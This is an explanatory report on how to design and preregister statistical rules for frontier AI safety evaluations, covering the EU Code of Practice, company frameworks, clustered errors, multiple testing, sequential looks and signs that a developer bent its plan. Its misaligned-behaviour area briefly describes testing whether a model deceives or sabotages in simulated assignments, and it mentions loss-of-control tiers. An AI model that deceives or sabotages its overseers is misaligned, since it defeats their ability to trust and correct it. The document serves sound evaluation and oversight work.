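Companies can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not release the model. The Code sets neither the scores nor the method for combining results from different tests, so a company can satisfy it with any of the four kinds of rule.

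OpenAI's governance framework is also its public summary under the Code, and it shows how much discretion the Code leaves. OpenAI uses words rather than scores to describe three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no developed tiers for harmful manipulation and prefers to monitor models after release, so no pre-release test score could raise an alarm in that area.

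SaferAI, a French non-profit, found similar gaps across the industry when it assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or which level of ability would make them pause development. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

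| Decision | What is public | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI clears a model after automated tests | The procedure, but not the scores | All-pass, subject to judgement |
| OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level | Some test results and expert findings | Judgement |
| OpenAI pauses an activity after a top-priority alert | The trigger and the 30-minute limit | Any signal |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Two evaluations with worse results | Judgement |
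| Anthropic finds Opus 4.6 below its AI research threshold | Test scores and the staff survey | Judgement |
| Google DeepMind prepares a response plan | The procedure | Any signal, then judgement |
| xAI's deployment limits of August 2025 | Two numeric limits | All-pass |

None of these decisions rests on an average across risk areas.

### The dispute between judgement and fixed rules

The argument for using judgement is that test scores are poor measures of danger. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have reflected flaws it had seen in training, and Opus 4.6 exceeded test thresholds that no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. A rule applied mechanically to those scores would have relied on bad evidence in both cases. Experts can also consider findings that nobody planned for, which are common with new models.

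Regulators argue for fixed rules in drug trials because people who decide how to read results after seeing them can usually find a respectable reason for the answer they prefer. The same argument applies to AI developers, who have a strong financial reason to release a finished model. Bias doesn't require dishonesty, because every evaluation has flaws and reviewers look harder for them when a result is unwelcome.

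If reviewers found a plausible reason to dismiss 30% of confirmed flags, whether or not the flags were correct, the retest rule described earlier would catch danger concentrated in one task 43% of the time instead of 61%. Flaws that make scores too low, such as weak prompting, may go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to investigate a low score.

OpenAI's decisions in August and September are evidence against the simplest version of this worry. In both cases judgement went against the company's commercial interest, delaying one model and cancelling the release of another. The decisions don't show how often judgement has favoured that interest, because there would be little public evidence of a danger that reviewers had explained away.

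The two sides conflict mainly when judgement can overturn an alarm. If judgement can only add caution, as when OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical before it had proof, a developer cannot use it to choose a favourable result. A fixed rule could therefore set the minimum response, and experts could still require more. The drawback is that a badly designed test would sometimes delay a safe model until the developer produced better evidence.

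A fixed rule also needs someone to enforce it. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and any company can rewrite its own framework. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Drug companies also write their own testing plans, but the FDA reviews them and decides whether the results are good enough.

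## Writing a plan for hundreds of AI evaluation tasks

A developer that wants to leave less to judgement has to write down, before testing, how it will use the results to make its decision. The plan below does this for the earlier example of 200 automated tasks, with 50 in each of four risk areas, 100 items per task and the danger line at half the items. The margins and results are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own margins.

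### Four areas and four primary studies

In each area, the 50 automated tasks can raise an alarm, and one primary study can support a rule-out claim if it shows that the model's true performance is below a set margin.

| Area | Primary study | Margin | Result that rules out danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 440 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with the internet, half of them also with the model | The model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points | Upper bound on the rise is below 15 points |
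| Cyber | Experts set the model to attack 36 well-protected test systems | It breaks into 10% of such systems | No break-ins |
| AI research | The model attempts 40 unpublished projects, and reviewers compare its work with a junior researcher's without knowing which is which | It does as well on 50% of projects | At most 13 successes |
| Misaligned behaviour | The model carries out 1,000 simulated assignments in which it could deceive or sabotage | It does so in 1% of assignments | At most 3 cases |

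The last column is based on each study's one-sided alpha of 0.025. If a model misbehaved in exactly 1% of assignments, the chance of three or fewer cases in 1,000 would be 1.0%, and the chance of four or fewer would be 2.9%. Three is therefore the highest count that supports the claim.

The sizes of the studies depend on how often a safe model should pass. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model, and the model doesn't help at all. For 97.5% power, the number of people per group is:

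(1.96 + 1.96)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.15² = 219

A model that also succeeds on 20% of the research projects, misbehaves once in 1,000 assignments and never breaks into a system would pass all four studies about 94% of the time.

The developer chooses safeguards area by area, so it makes four separate rule-out claims. If a model is at the margin in all four areas, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one can approach 10%. Testing each area at 0.625% would keep that chance within 2.5%, but the biology study would need 283 people per group. A single claim that the model is below the margin in every area would need no correction.

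*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* measures how much AI helps by dividing the success rate with AI by the rate without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning in itself. The paper also recommends a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contribute anything.

The rule-out claims need this much evidence because a rule that releases a model unless harm is proven is very lax. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an updated model that performed slightly worse than the tolerance allowed on one of 32 groups of test examples. A rule that blocked the update only for a statistically significant decline released it 99.7% of the time. Requiring proof that every group was within the tolerance cut this to 2.6%. With only one group to test,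 the lax rule released the bad update 92.7% of the time. The rate was higher with 32 groups because the correction for multiple tests made each decline harder to prove.

### What counts as one observation

The calculations for the 200 tasks treat each item as independent evidence. Clustered items, such as several bugs from one software project, add less information than the same number of unrelated items, because a model that can handle one can probably handle the others.

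Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. For every pair of items in the same cluster, the evaluator multiplies the two items' distances from the average score and adds up the products:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (sum of the products) / n²

Here n is the number of items, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. If the model tends to get a cluster's items all right or all wrong, most products are positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

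Clustered standard errors can be much larger than ordinary ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions were only as informative as about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, the ratio was 1.88.

When every cluster has m items, clustering multiplies the squared standard error by about 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. Suppose a cyber task has five items from each of 20 software projects, and r is 0.5. The factor is 3, so the 100 items count as about 33. A score of 61 then has a p-value of about 0.11 instead of 0.018. Ignoring clusters is more dangerous for a rule-out claim. With a score of 39, it gives an upper bound of 49%, just below the danger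 line, when the correct bound is about 56%.

*TACET* (Abuah, 2026) shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. Tacet is a programming tool that blocks statistical claims an analysis can't support. Abuah applied it to the public ranking of 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The ranking implies 8,911 pairwise comparisons. At least one system had solved 468 of the problems, which come from only 12 software repositories. Abuah found that 6,467 comparisons passed Bonferroni's correction when every problem was treated as independent, but none passed when each repository counted as one unit.

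No comparison could have passed the Bonferroni correction at the repository level. The test uses all 4,096 combinations of reversing or keeping the direction of the difference in each of the 12 repositories, so its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. The Bonferroni threshold for 8,911 comparisons is about 0.000006. Even a system that did better in all 12 repositories would fail, so the lack of passing comparisons doesn't show that the systems are equally good. The less strict Benjamini-Yekutieli method still accepted 2,038 comparisons.

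Treating the problems as independent is nevertheless a serious error. In Abuah's simulations of equally good systems, Bonferroni's method found at least one false difference 66% of the time with problems as the unit, and 1.6% of the time with clusters. Individual problems can be the unit if the claim concerns only these 12 repositories, but a claim about danger usually concerns software the model hasn't encountered, and so calls for clusters.

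The plan therefore requires evaluators to record the source of every item and, wherever possible, to take only one item from each source. Otherwise, they must check that the test can reach its threshold. With seven clusters, the smallest one-sided p-value in a test like Abuah's is 1/128, or 0.0078, so the task could never meet a threshold of 0.005.

Several answers to the same question also form a cluster. In an example by Miller, collecting two answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third. Collecting more answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

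### How many items each task needs

The number of independent items needed to detect a true success rate p₁ above a danger line p₀ is approximately:

n = [(a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The value of a depends on alpha, and the value of b depends on power. Both are 1.645 for a one-sided alpha of 0.05 and 95% power. With the line at 50%, detecting a true rate of 65% requires 115 items, and detecting 60% requires 266. The plan's 100 items give about a 91% chance of flagging a task with a true rate of 65%. For the clustered cyber task, 95% power would require 345 items (three times 115) from 69 projects.

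The Python library *evalci* has a power function for comparing two models, which calculates either the number of items needed to detect a given gap or the power a given number of items provides. Distinguishing a model at 60% from one at 50%, with 80% power and a two-sided alpha of 0.05, takes just under 400 items. Detecting the same gap from a fixed threshold takes about 194, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain. If some questions are harder for both models, fewer items are enough, and the library can simulate this.

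Small gaps can remain uncertain even on very large tests. *evalci* reanalyses nine models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction across all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Those three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

The retest needs another 200 items for each flagged task, and nobody knows in advance which tasks those will be. The developer can prepare and seal 40,000 extra items, enough for every task. If that is too expensive, people who haven't seen the scores can write new items for the flagged tasks and a few unflagged ones, so that the request doesn't reveal which tasks were flagged.

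### Trying many prompts and tools

The more set-ups (combinations of prompt, tools and number of attempts) evaluators try on the same items, the more the best score overstates the model's ability. Suppose several set-ups are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 5 points. On average, the best of three is 4.2 points too high, the best of ten 7.7 points and the best of 50 about 11 points. The bias is smaller when evaluators test all the set-ups on the same items, because the scores then rise and fall together.

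The same bias affects public rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that it raised one leaderboard score by 0.9 percentage points. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied models that convert text into numbers for search and similar uses. Most of their published scores were higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. The paper notes that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

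When testing for danger, evaluators should search for the best set-up because an attacker would too. But the best score is high partly because the set-up is better and partly because it was lucky with the items, and that luck would not help an attacker. Choosing the set-up on separate tuning items removes this luck from the score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats this separation by freezing a shortlist of set-ups and randomly splitting a separate pool of items many times, each time using one part to select a set-up and the other to score it.

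Models being compared need equal treatment. If a new model is scored on its best result from 50 set-ups and its predecessor on its best from three, the new one may look better only because more set-ups were tried. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends consistent prompting when comparing models. For tests of whether a model has a particular dangerous skill, the Forum suggests realistic but intensive efforts, including testing versions with fewer safety restrictions.

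The plan lets evaluators try up to 20 set-ups per task on separate tuning items. They keep the set-up with the highest danger score, even on tasks that measure misbehaviour, where a developer would prefer the lowest score. Comparisons with the previous model use the same standard set-up for both models.

### The alarm rule and the gate to expert studies

The alarm rule has three steps:

1. Evaluators run the chosen set-up on each task's 100 scoring items. A score of 59 or more flags the task. A model on the danger line would reach it 4.4% of the time.
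2. They retest each flagged task once, on 200 fresh items and with a different grader. A score of 119 or more confirms the flag. A model on the line would reach it about 0.4% of the time.
3. A confirmed flag raises the alarm for its area. The developer stops the release, restricts internal use and adds the flagged skill to the area's primary study.

If the model's true rate is exactly at the threshold in all 200 tasks, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. The rule detects a single task with a true rate of 65% about 87% of the time. Each area gets a fixed quarter of the alpha, so padding one area with extra tasks doesn't reduce the alpha for the others.

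People also grade a random sample of the answers to correct the automated grader's bias, even if the grader usually agrees with them. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

The alarm and the primary study together determine the decision for each area:

| Confirmed flag? | Primary study | Decision |
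|---|---|---|
| No | Rules out danger | No extra safeguards |
| No | Doesn't rule it out, or didn't take place | Release only with the safeguards for that capability threshold |
| Yes | Rules out danger, with the flagged skill included | Keep the safeguards until outside experts agree that the task was misleading |
| Yes | Doesn't rule it out, or didn't take place | No release until outside experts have tested the safeguards |

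A developer can therefore skip a primary study only if it adds the safeguards that a failed result would require. This makes the plan practical for companies that release models faster than they can run studies with hundreds of people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using benchmark scores to forecast how much a new model would help people, and running a new trial if the forecast passes a set level. This is a good use of the forecast, but a low forecast is a poor reason to skip a study, because it relies on data from older models and could miss a new skill.

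### Who may depart from the plan

The Frontier Model Forum warns that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. This is a good reason to allow changes to the plan, as long as they are recorded. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how the software around a model affects measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect. It describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

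Until the first scores exist, the evaluators may change anything in the plan, as long as they date each version. After that, they may add tests or safeguards on their own authority. Any change that could prevent an alarm or make a rule-out easier needs approval from a reviewer outside the company. The log for each change records:

- who asked for it and why
- which scores that person had already seen
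- who approved it and when
- the decision under both the old rule and the new one

The people who run the tests should not decide on release, a separation that the Frontier Model Forum also describes. Some test details may be too dangerous to publish, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in a secure register and review the methods before testing starts.

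The plan also needs to list the assumptions that its calculations can't check. Barnett and Thiergart would have developers justify, for example, the assumption that they have considered every important route to harm and brought out the model's full ability. They argue that development should stop if outside experts find these justifications inadequate. This standard is demanding because they also think nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions for AI systems that act on their own.

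### One set of results through to a decision

Suppose the evaluators find after the first round that a server fault cut off long answers in 12 AI research tasks, one of which they had flagged. With the outside reviewer's approval, they rerun all 12. Rerunning only the flagged task would have given it a second chance to pass and left the other 11 scores too low.

The flagged task scores 59 again. Across all four areas, five tasks reach 59 or more and go to the retest:

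| Task | First score out of 100 | Retest score out of 200 | Retest p-value | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology 12 | 59 | 97 | 0.69 | No |
| Biology 31 | 60 | 117 | 0.01 | No |
| Cyber 7 | 66 | 131 | Below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Cyber 22 | 61 | 108 | 0.14 | No |
| AI research 40 | 59 | 103 | 0.36 | No |

Biology 31 misses confirmation by two items. Under the plan, its flag is unconfirmed and the evaluators do not retest it again, though a worried evaluator might want a third test. Combining both rounds gives 177 successes out of 300, with a p-value of 0.001, which would also miss Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00025 for 200 tasks. The evaluators still report the score, though the developer might want to forget it, and they may add this skill to the biology study because doing so only adds caution.

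The primary studies then give these results:

| Area | Result | Upper bound | Margin | Danger ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50 of 220 novices succeed with the model, 44 of 220 without | Rise of 10.4 points | 15 points | Yes |
| Cyber | 2 break-ins on 36 systems | 18.7% | 10% | No |
| AI research | 9 successes on 40 projects | 38% | 50% | Yes |
| Misaligned behaviour | 5 cases in 1,000 assignments | 1.2% | 1% | No |

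The model needs no extra safeguards in biology or AI research. In cyber, it has a confirmed flag and two break-ins, so the developer can't release it until outside experts have tested the cyber safeguards. In misaligned behaviour, no automated task raised a flag, and the observed rate of 0.5% is below the margin. But the upper bound on the rate is above the margin, so the developer must also add the safeguards for that area, such as closer monitoring.

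The developer may want to run another 1,000 assignments to bring the bound below 1%. With 2,000 assignments, 11 or fewer cases would rule out danger, so up to six more would be acceptable. But a model that misbehaves exactly 1% of the time would then have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would rise from 1.0% to about 2.7%, above the permitted 2.5%. The developer can take a second look only if the plan included one, with stricter limits.

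### Repeated looks at the same model

This problem arises in drug trials when researchers analyse the data several times as patients complete treatment. If they test at the 0.05 level at each of five evenly spaced looks, a useless drug appears to have an effect at least once about 14% of the time. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes three ways to prevent this with five looks. Pocock's method uses a threshold of about 0.016 at every look. Peto's uses 0.001 for the first four looks and 0.05 for the last. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it to about 0.04 by the last look.

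Alpha spending achieves the same without fixing the exact times of the looks. The researchers choose a function that determines how much alpha they may have used by the time they have a given share of the data, t. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives one that resembles Pocock's method:

alpha used = alpha × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t)

The table compares it with a function that resembles the O'Brien-Fleming method, for a total alpha of 0.05:

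| Share of the data collected | Pocock type | O'Brien-Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| 75% | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| 100% | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots after a stroke used alpha spending. It stopped after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, because the p-value of 0.004 was below the 0.0125 threshold for that point.

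An O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary suits rule-out claims because it makes it almost impossible to clear a model on little data. A Pocock-type boundary suits alarms, where an early warning is valuable. Ciolino and colleagues add that interim looks that can only stop a trial for lack of promise don't raise the type I error. Likewise, an early look that can only end an attempt to clear a model doesn't make wrongful clearance more likely.

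Some tests have no planned number of looks. For example, red-teamers may choose each attack based on the last and stop when they like. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) handles such cases with e-values, which work like winnings in a fair betting game. Suppose an evaluator starts with 1 unit and bets that a model's success rate is above a danger line of 50%. The winnings grow by 30% after each success and shrink by 30% after each failure. If the true success rate is exactly 50%, the expected winnings stay at 1, and the chance that they ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every item and raise a flag if the winnings reach 20, with a type I error of at most 5%.

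This freedom makes the test less sensitive. A score of 61 out of 100 produces winnings of only 8.1, and the score must reach 63 for the winnings to pass 20. A single planned test at 0.05 requires a score of 59.

### Testing one version after another

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and they later release updated versions. Each is a different model, so testing each one adds another chance of error. The plan lets evaluators test checkpoints at the 0.05 level without correction, because a flag at that stage leads only to closer testing. The full alarm rule and the rule-out studies apply to one release candidate, which the developer must choose and freeze first.

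Without that requirement, a developer could test many candidates and release whichever passes. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too bad to release. When the developer could choose any candidate that passed at 0.05, it released a bad one 97.5% of the time. Dividing alpha by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Zhang, Wu and Qian also require fresh data after a failure, unless the plan already provided for another look. Otherwise, the developer could keep adjusting the model and retesting it on the same items until it happened to pass.

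Even with fresh data, the chance of at least one wrongful clearance grows with each release. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods that carry an error budget forward when nobody knows how many tests will follow. In alpha-investing, each test uses some of the budget and each positive result restores some. Tacet starts with a budget of 0.025, uses half of what remains as the threshold for each test, and adds 0.025 after a success. Two comparisons with p-values of 0.002 and 0.014 both succeed in that order, because the first success raises the threshold from 0.0125 to about 0.019. In the reverse order, only the comparison with a p-value of 0.002 succeeds, because 0.014 is above the initial threshold of 0.0125.

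Earning alpha back is reasonable in a long search for discoveries but not in decisions to clear AI models. In those decisions, a positive result is a clearance, so each cleared model would make the test more lenient for the next one, even if that model is dangerous.

A fixed budget avoids this. The developer could give the first release half of a total alpha of 0.025, the second a quarter and so on, and the total would never exceed 0.025. But the sixth release would have only 0.0004, so even safe models would rarely pass without very large studies. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, use a moving window instead. Each test uses up alpha, which becomes available again once the test is old enough to leave the window. A developer with four releases a year could test each at 0.00625. This limits the chance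 of any wrongful clearance to 2.5% a year, but the chance over the model family's lifetime can be higher. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) aims to limit the chance of ever deploying a version with too high an error rate, for AI systems that analyse data.

Feng and colleagues also describe bio-creep, a gradual decline that occurs when each version only has to be "not much worse" than the last. In one of their simulations, a company kept proposing medical software that was slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on another. When the policy compared each version only with the last approved one, the final version was clearly worse than the original on both measures. Requiring each version to be acceptable against all earlier approved ones prevented this. The plan's danger lines and margins are fixed, so they can't drift this way. However, a rule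 that a new model must be no more deceptive than its predecessor can allow the same gradual decline, so evaluators should also compare the new model with an older reference model.

### Signs that someone bent the plan

A reviewer can check a plan only against records that the developer couldn't have altered. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, calls for a public or timestamped plan that predates the evaluation and includes the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks. An outside body should also hold the sealed retest items and receive the run logs directly.

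Any of the signs below can have an innocent explanation, so the reviewer should recalculate the decision under the original plan and examine most closely the changes that reverse it.

| Sign | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Someone redrew the family by dropping a task or calling it exploratory | The dated task list, compared with a log of every run |
| Someone padded the family with harmless tasks | The date and reason for each addition, and older models' scores on the task |
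| The developer skipped a gate by releasing the model before the primary study or without the safeguards | The dates of the retests, the study, the safety tests and the release |
| Someone moved a danger line, a margin or an alpha | The plan's version history and the time of the first score |
| Evaluators repeated a retest until the model passed | Server logs of every call to the model, and the number of sealed items left |
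| Evaluators made little effort to bring out dangerous abilities | The set-ups they tried on this model and its predecessor, and the score of a model known to be dangerous |
| Tuning items reappeared in the final score | The identification numbers of the items in each set |
| Evaluators counted clustered items as independent | Item-by-item results with the source of each item |
| Evaluators looked for faults only in unwelcome results | The list of excluded items and reruns, with scores before and after |
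| The developer released a different version from the one it tested | Digital fingerprints of both sets of model files |
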